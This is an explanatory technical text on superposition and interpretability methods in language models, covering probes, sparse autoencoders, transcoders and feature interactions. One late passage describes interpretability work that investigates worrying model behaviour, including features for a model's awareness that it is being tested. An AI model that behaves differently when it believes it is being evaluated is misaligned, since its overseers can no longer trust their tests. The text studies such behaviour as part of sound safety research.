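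Elhage and colleagues had already studied features that always activate together. Their network put such features at right angles if it had room, side by side if it had less, and merged them into one direction if it had too little room for both. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, showed the extent of this effect when the correlations come from real text. They kept the toy model's design but used the 10,000 most frequent words on Wikipedia, excluding common function words, as the features. Each input recorded which of these words occurred in a passage of 20 lines or paragraphs.

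The months formed a circle, as in the word vectors described earlier, and words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with. "December" contributed to the reading for "Christmas", but when all the months were present, their contributions almost cancelled out. Although no two months were at right angles, a readout without a ReLU explained 98% of their variance, compared with at most 50% for the opposite pair at the start of this section.

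Words connected with the Beatles depended on context even more. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real passages, the network explained more than half of the word's variance, and context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. The ReLU and a negative bias kept the same context from producing "Beatles" when the word was absent. The same feature can therefore be subject to both helpful interference and interference that the ReLU has to remove.

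The arrangement the network learns depends on how many dimensions it has. Prieto and colleagues trained it on 12 artificial features that were correlated in a cycle, like the months. With fewer than 6 dimensions, it arranged the features in a circle. With 6 to 10, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it put every feature at right angles to the others. On the Wikipedia data, words with related meanings formed clusters in a network with 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them.

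This corrects the picture of features spreading out as evenly as possible, which assumed that they were independent. Language models also arrange features in clusters and circles, and they are usually trained with weight decay, so the same mechanism could be at work in them. However, Prieto and colleagues' network only reproduces its input, and they don't yet have a full theory of when each arrangement forms. They also showed that a map can form without any correlations. A network trained to predict which of two American cities was further north or west learned the cities' coordinates, although no pair of cities appeared more than once.

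Relying on correlated features causes errors when one appears without the other. In the two-feature example, both readings are then half the strength of the feature that is present. Vompa makes a similar point with "Christmas in July", an unusual combination that a model should be able to represent without help from correlated features.

### Neurons that respond to several things

Researchers began to study superposition partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The toy model offers an explanation. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that individual neurons mattered, polysemantic neurons replaced neurons that each served one feature as the features became sparser.

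But a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and the survey both point out. There are at least three other explanations:

- **Rotation.** Two features can lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, although they don't interfere and there are no more features than dimensions.
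- **Accidents of training.** Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with enough neurons for every feature. Random starting weights sometimes favored the same neuron for two features, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity could keep them together.
- **Misleading labels.** People usually interpret a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it most. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent themes in such texts for random directions about as often as for neurons, so some of a neuron's apparent meanings may not correspond to features at all.

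These explanations are compatible with superposition, and several could apply to the same neuron. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. To show that a layer is in superposition, researchers must find more features than the layer has dimensions and recover all of them from the activations.

### Evidence from language models and scaling laws

A typical language model's unembedding has many more token vectors than dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be at right angles and some must overlap. The argument for overlap in the layers between the embedding and unembedding is indirect. Models seem to represent far more properties than their residual streams have dimensions, and if most of these properties are represented as directions, many of the directions must overlap. We do not know how many features a real layer holds or how many are active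 at once, so we cannot simply put a language model's width into the formulas above.

One proposed piece of evidence is the way loss falls as models get wider. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that interference causes this. In its version of the toy model, nearly all features have a direction, and the loss depends mainly on the squared overlaps between those directions. These average about 1/d, so the loss should fall as 1/d. The survey reports that the fit to openly available language models gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

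The match is suggestive, but it rests on several simplifications. Liu and colleagues treated each token as one feature and examined overlaps only in the unembedding, not in the layers where most of the computation takes place. Wider language models also usually have more layers, so the fitted exponent may not reflect width alone. The prediction also depends on how steeply feature frequencies fall. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−α) and α is large enough, the toy model's exponent becomes about 2(α − 1) instead of 1. For tokens, α is close to 1, where the 1/d prediction should hold, but nobody knows its value for the features inside a model. In Guo and colleagues' model, the loss falls as 1/d only once the layer is wide enough to store every feature. A more direct test would change the amount of interference in a language model without changing its width,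 and check whether the loss changes by the predicted amount.

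## How researchers extract features from trained models

Researchers have to find the features in a language model, unlike in a toy model. They can name a property in advance and test whether the activations encode it, or they can have a program search the activations for recurring directions and then work out what each direction means.

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a model's activations encode a property that researchers have chosen in advance, such as whether a text is in French. They record the model's activation vectors x for French and non-French texts, then fit a vector w and a constant b so that ⟨w, x⟩ + b is positive for French texts and negative for the others. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations contain the information in a form that a single neuron could extract.

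A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information, since probes can read many properties of the input even from networks with random weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, reports that probes on an untrained chess transformer scored 0.89 out of 1 at predicting whether a player could still castle. Castling rights correlate with the number of moves played, which is easy to read from a game's transcript. Probes also find only what people think to look for, which is why the Othello probes for black and white pieces did poorly.

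The survey separates six claims about a feature and the evidence that each one needs:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The activation carries information about the feature | Some readout beats a guess that ignores the activation |
| 2. The feature is accessible | A stated kind of readout, such as a weighted sum, recovers it within a stated error |
| 3. The direction is correct | The method recovers the feature's own direction, up to sign and scale |
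| 4. A reconstruction can replace the activation | The model behaves the same after the swap |
| 5. The feature affects behavior | Changing the feature changes the output by the claimed route |
| 6. The features explain the computation | The explanation predicts the results of new interventions |

A successful probe supports the first two claims. A later claim can be true even when an earlier one is false. For example, a reconstruction can preserve a model's behavior even if it is built from the wrong directions.

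### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a strength for every dictionary feature:

fᵢ = ReLU(⟨uᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)

Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by that strength and adds up the results, along with a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

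There are usually many times more dictionary features than dimensions, so countless combinations could produce the same activation. Training selects among them by minimizing the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Multiplying each strength by the length of its direction prevents the network from reducing the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

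The penalty also makes active features look weaker than they are. If a single feature has true strength a, estimated strength f and a direction of length 1, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder estimates a feature of strength 1 as 0.9 and misses any feature weaker than 0.1. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest strengths, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature and leave strengths above it unchanged.

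Supporters of this one-step encoder argue that if finding a feature takes a slow search, as in compressed sensing, the model probably cannot use that feature either. According to the survey, nobody has tested this.

Training produces feature directions without labels, so researchers collect the texts that activate each one most and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. They then test the description by giving it to a second model, which uses it alone to predict which of some new texts activate the feature. This test is important because Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that people find themes even in the top texts for random directions. Even a label that passes describes only when the feature is active, not how it affects the model.

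### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the activations at one point in the model, while a transcoder learns to produce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Each transcoder feature therefore acts as a small rule that adds a particular direction to the residual stream when the layer's input contains a particular pattern.

Because the stream adds up the outputs of all layers, the direct contribution of feature i to the total input of feature j in a later transcoder is

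fᵢ ⟨dᵢ, uⱼ⟩

The strength fᵢ depends on the text, but the inner product depends only on the weights, so researchers can work out part of how two features interact without running the model. With ordinary autoencoders, the path between two features passes through the feed-forward layer's nonlinearity, so the whole effect depends on the text.

The formula describes the transcoder, so it describes the model only as well as the transcoder imitates it. Even a transcoder that produces the right output can compute it differently from the model. The survey reports conflicting results on accuracy. The researchers who introduced transcoders found them at least as good as autoencoders on three small models, while another team found them strictly worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

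### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Early autoencoders worked on small models, and it was unclear whether they would work on large ones. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, gave the first large demonstration. They trained three dictionaries on the middle of the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic:

| Dictionary features | Inactive in a sample of 10 million tokens | Features for San Francisco |
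|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11 |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. Another feature responded to errors in code, including division by zero and the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme. It did not respond to "rihgt" in an English sentence. The features were not simply copies of neurons, since 82% of those in the smallest dictionary had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

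The researchers then changed features by hand. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Setting the code-error feature to three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for correct code, while a large negative value made it give the output that buggy code would have produced if the bug were fixed. A feature for addition made the model report that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3.

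These interventions support the fifth claim for the features the researchers tested, which a probe alone could not have done. However, according to the survey, the examples are selected successes, and the researchers tuned the strengths by hand. Most of the strengths were far outside the normal range, so the examples show that a direction can produce a behavior but are weaker evidence of what it does at ordinary strengths.

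Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs in their largest dictionary, although Claude could list them all. A concept had roughly an even chance of having its own feature if its frequency in text was about one divided by the number of active features in the dictionary. For the largest dictionary, this is about once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion active features for the same chance. The researchers thought finding every feature with their method would take much more computation than training Claude had. They also had no direct way to tell whether a dictionary was right, since the loss measures only accuracy and sparsity.

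### Splitting and absorption

The growing number of San Francisco features is an example of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Some splits are harmless because the resulting features are easy to understand. For example, in *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for words starting with a capital "L" and another for words starting with a lowercase "l". Some apparent duplicates could also reflect how the model tracks which object has a property.

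But a dictionary can also split a feature that contains no finer features. The survey describes a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with two true features. Over a wide range of λ, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. The number of features in a dictionary is therefore not an estimate of the number in the model.

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to mean "starts with S" but was inactive on the word "short". A feature for "short" was active, and its direction included part of the "starts with S" direction. Setting the "short" feature to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter, but this no longer had a significant effect after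 the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction.

The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let s and t be directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, for "starts with S" and "short". The activation for "short" is s + t, and an autoencoder can represent it in two ways:

- With separate features for s and t, both are active at strength 1, and the penalty is 2λ.
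- With one feature for s and another for s + t, only the second is active. Its direction has a length of √2, so the penalty is 1.41λ.

Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly and do equally well on other words with "S", so training favors the second. The encoder can keep the first feature inactive on "short" by using the reading vector s − t, which gives 1 − 1 = 0.

Absorption does not require superposition, in which feature directions overlap. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features whose directions were at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. An autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another.

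The researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with average rates of up to about 35%. Those rates come from a single spelling task and depend on thresholds they chose. According to the survey, the Matryoshka design, which also trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the large one, cut absorption on this task from 0.49 to 0.05 but explained two percentage points less variance. With most dictionaries, though, an inactive feature is poor evidence that its concept is absent.

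### Different dictionaries from the same data

If dictionary features were the model's own features, training the dictionary twice should find the same ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that often fewer than half of the features reappear when only the random seed changes. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones vary. The survey also covers work by Leask and colleagues, who found a close match for 94% of the features in a small dictionary of 3,072, so the share varies a lot between experiments. Even when feature directions are stable, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the strengths an autoencoder assigns to them can differ between runs.

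The unstable features may matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns, and as a group they covered similar subspaces in each run. Two runs can learn different pairs of axes for the same plane, for example. These results support the third claim for some features but not for a whole dictionary. Agreement between runs is also not proof, because the training objective favors absorbing general features into specific ones in every run.

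### What the dictionary leaves out

Researchers call the part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct its dark matter. In Claude 3 Sonnet, it was up to 35% of the variance. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the survey gives the unexplained share for a dictionary of m features as

0.186 + 2.708 m^(−0.317)

The error is about 25% with 131,072 features and 22% with a million. Extrapolating to larger dictionaries than the researchers trained suggests that it never falls below 18.6%. A linear formula can predict part of the error from the activation, so the error is not just noise. It probably includes rare features, shrinkage, and structure that is not sparse.

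Unexplained variance is a poor measure of unexplained behavior. In one model, an ordinary autoencoder had 593 features near a single high-variance direction, although changing that direction hardly affected the output except at the first token. Low-variance parts of an activation can also have large effects. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) divided concepts' activation vectors into a part built from 16 directions with known effects on the model's words, and a remainder. The first part typically held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's part brought the other concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. To find out how much of a model's behavior a reconstruction preserves, researchers therefore have to run the model on the reconstruction and measure its behavior.

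### Dictionaries with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual tests can distinguish a good dictionary from a nearly random one. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them frequent ones. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%.

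This test may be harder than the real task because its artificial data has more active features relative to the available dimensions. The compressed sensing formula k log(n/k) roughly estimates how many dimensions are needed to recover k active features out of n. For the artificial data, with 20 of 3,200 features active, it gives about 102, slightly more than the 100 dimensions available. For the dictionaries that the same researchers trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 160 of 73,728 features active, it gives about 980, well below the model's 2,304 dimensions, though we do not know how many features are really active in Gemma. The test still shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right directions.

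On Gemma, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with ones whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The scores were close:

| Test | Normal | Near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activity from a label | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

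Directions kept near their random starting values can still move substantially toward true features. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Frozen directions are a stricter control, and they did much worse on two of the tests, explaining 0.58 of the variance and scoring 0.57–0.62 on changing facts. They did as well as trained directions at detecting concepts in at least one setting. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, one is likely to correlate with the concept by chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemma 3 4B, where a dictionary read from the unembedding matrix, with no training of its own, kept 92–100% of a trained autoencoder's above-chance accuracy at detecting concepts.

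Other tests do distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones. The survey reports that a frozen dictionary did markedly worse when researchers edited a few features to control a model's behavior on a grammatical task. Dictionaries trained on a chess model scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries trained on a network with random weights. But linear probes scored 0.98, so even the good dictionaries missed information that was easy to read. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained and frozen dictionaries on models of satellite data. In one model, the trained dictionaries left 8.4% of the variance unexplained, while the frozen ones left nearly half.

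### Why researchers still use them

Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not the method itself. The best argument for the method is that it can reveal properties nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues add that researchers only need to train a dictionary once, whereas each probe needs its own labeled examples.

For properties that people can name, simpler methods usually work better than autoencoder features. The survey describes a comparison on 500 concepts in which probes and other supervised methods detected the concepts better than the features did. At steering the model toward a concept, the features scored 0.165 out of 2, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Part of the gap came from poor labels, since better labeling and selection brought the features close to a fine-tuning method, though still below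 prompting. These comparisons do not measure how useful the features are for discovering unexpected concepts.

In June 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team was using autoencoders for discovery. The team starts with a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly, then looks for active features that might explain the behavior, such as one for the model's awareness that someone is testing it. The main difficulties it reports are that a conversation can produce millions of feature activations and that many of them concern only syntax or particular words. Training an autoencoder on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation greatly reduces the number. A language model judging the results preferred these features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time, although they were worse for picking out one turn from ten (74% against 95%). Missing or split features do less harm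 when researchers use a dictionary of features only to suggest hypotheses for further tests than when they rely on it to show that a concept is absent.

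## How one feature acts on another through the weights

A dictionary describes which features a model represents, but not how they produce the other features that a prediction depends on. A transformer produces features from other features in two ways. A feed-forward layer combines features at one token into new features at the same token. In an attention head, features at two tokens together determine what moves from one token to the other.

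### Combining two features with a threshold

To predict "mustard" after "hot dog", a model needs a feature for the food, which neither word provides by itself. Suppose the residual stream at "dog" contains a feature a for the current token "dog" and a feature b for "the previous token was 'hot'", which an earlier attention head added. A feed-forward neuron that gives each feature a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1 computes

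ReLU(a + b − 1)

If only one of the features is present, at strength 1, the result is 0. If both are present at that strength, the result is 1, and the neuron's output weights add a direction for the food to the stream. Later layers can read this direction like any other feature. Without the ReLU, "hot" and "dog" could only make separate contributions, so "hot soup" and "big dog" would also raise the score of "mustard".

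Interference makes the threshold harder to set. Suppose a third feature c, "the previous token was 'warm'", has a direction that overlaps with the neuron's input weights, so that it adds 0.2 to the sum. The neuron then responds slightly to "warm dog", and only a higher threshold prevents this:

| Text | Sum a + b + 0.2c | Output with bias −1 | Output with bias −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "big dog" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
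| "warm dog" | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "hot dog" | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |

Larger output weights can make up for the weaker response to "hot dog". But if five such features could be active together, their interference would add up to 1 and the bias would have to be −2, which would make the output for "hot dog" 0 too. A threshold can separate the cases only if the total interference is smaller than the contribution of one real feature.

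Neurons can also cancel one another's errors. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute the absolute value of many sparse features. Computing |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) takes two neurons, but the network had too few to give each feature its own pair, so features shared neurons. One neuron helped compute one feature's absolute value but also raised an unrelated output. A second neuron pushed that output below zero, and a final ReLU then set it to zero.

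### Virtual weights

In the "hot dog" example, we chose the weights by hand. In a trained model, we can calculate the direct effect of one feature on another from three things: the direction dᵢ that the first feature writes, the direction uⱼ that the second feature reads, and the matrix W of any weights between them. The virtual weight from feature i to feature j is

⟨uⱼ, W dᵢ⟩

On the direct path through the residual stream, there is no W, and the virtual weight is ⟨uⱼ, dᵢ⟩, as between transcoder features. On a path through an attention head, W is the matrix that transforms what the head copies. Feature i raises the input to feature j if the virtual weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. To get the effect on a particular text, we multiply the virtual weight by the strength of feature i and, on a path through a head, by the head's attention weight.

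Elhage and colleagues introduced virtual weights in 2021 to connect whole layers, even ones far apart. The simplest case connects a token's embedding directly to the unembedding. A model with no layers in between can at best learn how often each token follows another. In larger models, this path still helps with pairs that general grammar does not explain, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

### Matching pairs of features in attention

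An attention head first gives each earlier token a score. If x_q is the residual stream at the current token and x_k is the stream at an earlier one, the score is ⟨x_q, W_QK x_k⟩, where W_QK is a matrix of trained weights. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, replaced both vectors with sums of features from sparse autoencoders. The score then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

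score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ ⟨vᵢ, W_QK vⱼ⟩

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the current token (the query side), and bⱼ is the strength of feature j at the earlier token (the key side). The full formula also has terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. Each feature-pair term multiplies two strengths, so a pair contributes only if both of its features are present. An attention score can therefore detect a combination of features without a threshold, provided that one is at each of the two tokens it compares.

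A softmax over all the scores gives the attention A that the head pays to each token. The head then uses a second matrix, W_OV, to transform what it copies. Feature j at the earlier token adds

A bⱼ ⟨vₜ, W_OV vⱼ⟩

along the direction of a feature t at the current token. The two matrices have separate roles, since W_QK determines which tokens the head copies from and W_OV determines what the copied features become.

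### How an induction head works

Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head can supply "Sally", the token that followed the earlier "Aunt". In Anthropic's July 2025 updates, Olah described this mechanism with three related features for any property X. The feature X means that the current token has the property, prev(X) means that the previous token had it, and say(X) makes the model produce a token that has it. In this notation, induction takes three steps:

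1. At "Sally", a previous-token head attends to "Aunt" and copies the "Aunt" feature as prev(Aunt).
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head compares the "Aunt" feature there with the features at earlier tokens. Its W_QK gives a large weight to the pair Aunt and prev(Aunt), so "Sally" gets a high score.
3. The head's W_OV turns the "Sally" feature into say(Sally), which raises the logit for "Sally".

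Suppose that in the second step this pair adds 3 to the score of "Sally", a general preference for names adds 1, and the other 13 tokens score 0. The head's attention to "Sally" is then e⁴/(e⁴ + 13) = 81%. Without prev(Aunt), the score would be 1 and the attention 17%.

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, because the first step has to come before the second. Olah expects the direction for prev(X) to be roughly a fixed linear transformation of the direction for X. If so, the head can use one matrix to match every X with its own prev(X), instead of storing a separate rule for each name. This would work even for words that never appeared together in training.

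Kamath and colleagues looked for this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, and found a messier version. At "Sally", the important feature pairs matched "first name" on the query side with "title before a name" on the key side, so these heads attended to a title, not simply to the previous token. At the second "Aunt", some pairs favored any name and others favored the names of aunts and uncles.

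The researchers then removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the score calculation of the heads they had identified, about 3–10% of all heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the pairs mattered on this prompt. They had to change many heads apparently because other heads compensated. When they held the attention of the other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

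A score can also combine several independent matches. When "Aunt Mary Sue" appears earlier and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", one match connects "Mary" to "the token after Mary", and another connects two features for the names of aunts and uncles. Pairs that take one feature from each match, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little.

The same method revealed heads that check whether two things fit together. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores in one set of heads and lowered them in another, while "red" and "banana" did the opposite. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input used to compute these heads' scores changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the color of a banana first and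 then compare it with the stated color, but they found no clear evidence of this.

These sums explain a token's score, but its attention also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. The researchers still have to search by hand for features that keep a head from attending elsewhere, and in the induction example they left out the effect of word position. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable, low-dimensional parts, and finds that scores are high when the features of a query and a key align within these parts.

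### Why computing costs more than storing

A layer can store many more features than it has dimensions, but computing new features takes more neurons than storing them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that compute m ANDs, each of which is on when two particular inputs are both on. If only a fixed number of features are active at once, storing the m results takes a number of neurons proportional to log m. Computing them takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons.

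To compute many ANDs, a layer needs weights that specify which inputs go with which output. A million different ANDs can be listed in 1,000,000! orders, and it takes about 18.5 million bits to specify one of them. A layer with n inputs and n outputs has n² weights, so if each weight held one bit, a single layer would need about 4,300 neurons to hold that much information. Storing the results doesn't require this information, only enough dimensions to keep their directions distinct.

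Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to this limit. It assigns each AND a random set of neurons, and each of the AND's two inputs adds 1 to every neuron in that set. With a bias of −1, these neurons turn on only if both inputs are active. Suppose two ANDs have sets of eight neurons that overlap in one, and one input of each is active. The shared neuron receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and turns on even though neither AND is true. The next layer averages over each set of eight, so this error contributes only 0.125, while a true AND gives 1. A threshold of ½ removes the error, so such layers can be stacked without errors building up. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit later found the same technique in small networks trained by gradient descent.

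The lower bound applies to a design that must be able to compute any such list, but a particular list may need far fewer neurons. The survey describes a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes the AND of every pair of d inputs. Its width grows roughly as √d, although it has about d²/2 outputs. Because every pair is on the list, the weights do not have to encode which pairs were chosen. Adler and Shavit's own construction needs many more neurons when many inputs are active. With v active at once, its width grows by a factor of v · 2ᵛ times a logarithm, and v · 2ᵛ is 10,240 for ten inputs. Both results are about on/off features, whereas features in a language model have continuous strengths.

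Hänni and colleagues showed that the AND of any two features can be read from the outputs of a suitable random layer with a weighted sum. Finding an AND with a probe therefore does not show that training created it.

### Fifty neurons for a hundred functions

Researchers have disputed whether gradient descent found such shared circuits in one small network. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. The obvious solution gives 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignores the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than that solution, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

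Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another source for the gain. The network carried its 100 inputs in random directions that overlapped slightly, so a little of each input leaked into the other outputs. The neurons could lower the loss by correcting this leak, which is equivalent to learning

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

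where the matrix M contains the overlaps. When the researchers set M to zero, the trained network did no better than the obvious solution.

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the leak and changed the loss from the square of the error to its fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily. For example, the squared errors add up to about 50 whether the network has errors of 1 on 50 outputs or errors of 0.71 on all 100, but the fourth powers add up to 50 in the first case and about 25 in the second. The network still ignored half the inputs when trained with squared error, but with the fourth power it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of the obvious solution.

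The new network gives each input a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron takes part in 10 to 12 codes. When the researchers moved the activations caused by one input to the neurons of another input's code, the strongest output was always the one for the second input. They also replaced the weights with a version that used only the list of codes and three numbers, which raised the loss by 13%. This is strong evidence that the network computes in superposition, although its outputs are too weak, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1.

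Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so the dispute is partly researchers correcting their own earlier interpretation. The loss function matters in all of these results. Squared error was enough to make Elhage and colleagues' toy model store features in superposition, but not enough to make this network compute in superposition. Language models are trained on the logarithm of a probability, and these experiments did not test that loss.

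### A claim about combinations in a language model

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, argues that language models also encode combinations of features in a form that a sum of the features misses. For example, "surprise" suggests joy with "birthday" but anxiety with "diagnosis". Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA, a three-billion-parameter model, and then tried to predict the autoencoder's error using a weighted sum of its features and products of pairs of features.

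This reduced the error by about 23%, but 95.5% of the improvement came from the weighted sum and 4.5% from the products. Claflin acknowledges that a much larger autoencoder might learn some of what the sum added. The products are also weak evidence that the model encodes pairs nonlinearly, because the autoencoder itself can create the kind of errors they correct. In feature absorption, for example, a general feature fails to activate exactly when a more specific one is active.

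Claflin also changed one of the 7,500 combination features and measured the scores of formal, casual, emotional and neutral words. The effects of formality and emotion were not additive (p = 0.027). However, Claflin had picked this feature for its strong response to the same four conditions, and the texts that most activated such features showed only words like "that" or punctuation. The result comes from one layer of one model, so it justifies looking for nonlinear codes but does not establish that they are common.

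### Interference weights

If features overlap, the virtual weights between them cannot all be set independently. A model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream has about 16.8 million virtual weights, one for each pair of current and next tokens, but its embedding and unembedding contain only 2.1 million numbers to set them. Training that improves a useful virtual weight therefore also changes others.

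*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025) examines interference weights, which are virtual weights that do not help the model or that make it worse. Olah, Turner and Conerly trained a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions twice, from different random starts. The useful weights were positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a more elaborate toy model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not separate the two kinds.

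Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same problem in a transformer trained on real text. It has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and the vocabulary and width of the example above. They used a transcoder to divide its feed-forward layer into 4,096 features and calculated every virtual weight. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions:

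| Path | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Inputs to next-token scores | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to features | 21.0 million |
| Features to next-token scores | 16.8 million |
| Inputs through four attention heads to next-token scores | 83.9 million |
| Inputs through four attention heads to features | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs in the four heads' attention scores | 104.9 million |

One clear interference weight appears when the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE". The correct token after "IN" is "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" to any next token favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight connects two tokens, so a poor dictionary of features cannot have caused it. It usually does little harm because other paths lower the score of "utions".

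### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues therefore measured what each weight does. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without it. For a weight w from a source of strength s to a next token j, which the model gives a probability of pⱼ, this is

½ w² × the average of s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

Its helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when the weight is set to zero. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness, because the loss falls without it. For two made-up weights from a token, averaged over the places where that token occurs, the formulas give:

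| | Large weight, unlikely next token | Smaller weight, likely next token |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 1 |
| Probability the model gives the next token | 0.1% | 30% |
| How often it is correct | Never | 30% of the time |
| Effectiveness | 0.002 | 0.105 |
| Helpfulness | −0.0009 | 0.090 |

The larger weight has about a fiftieth of the smaller one's effect. In the real model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness put "T" first and "E" second.

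Large weights can be misleading, but the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text were helpful and pointed to Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters. Across the whole model, the most effective weights were helpful, while moderately effective weights included both helpful and harmful ones.

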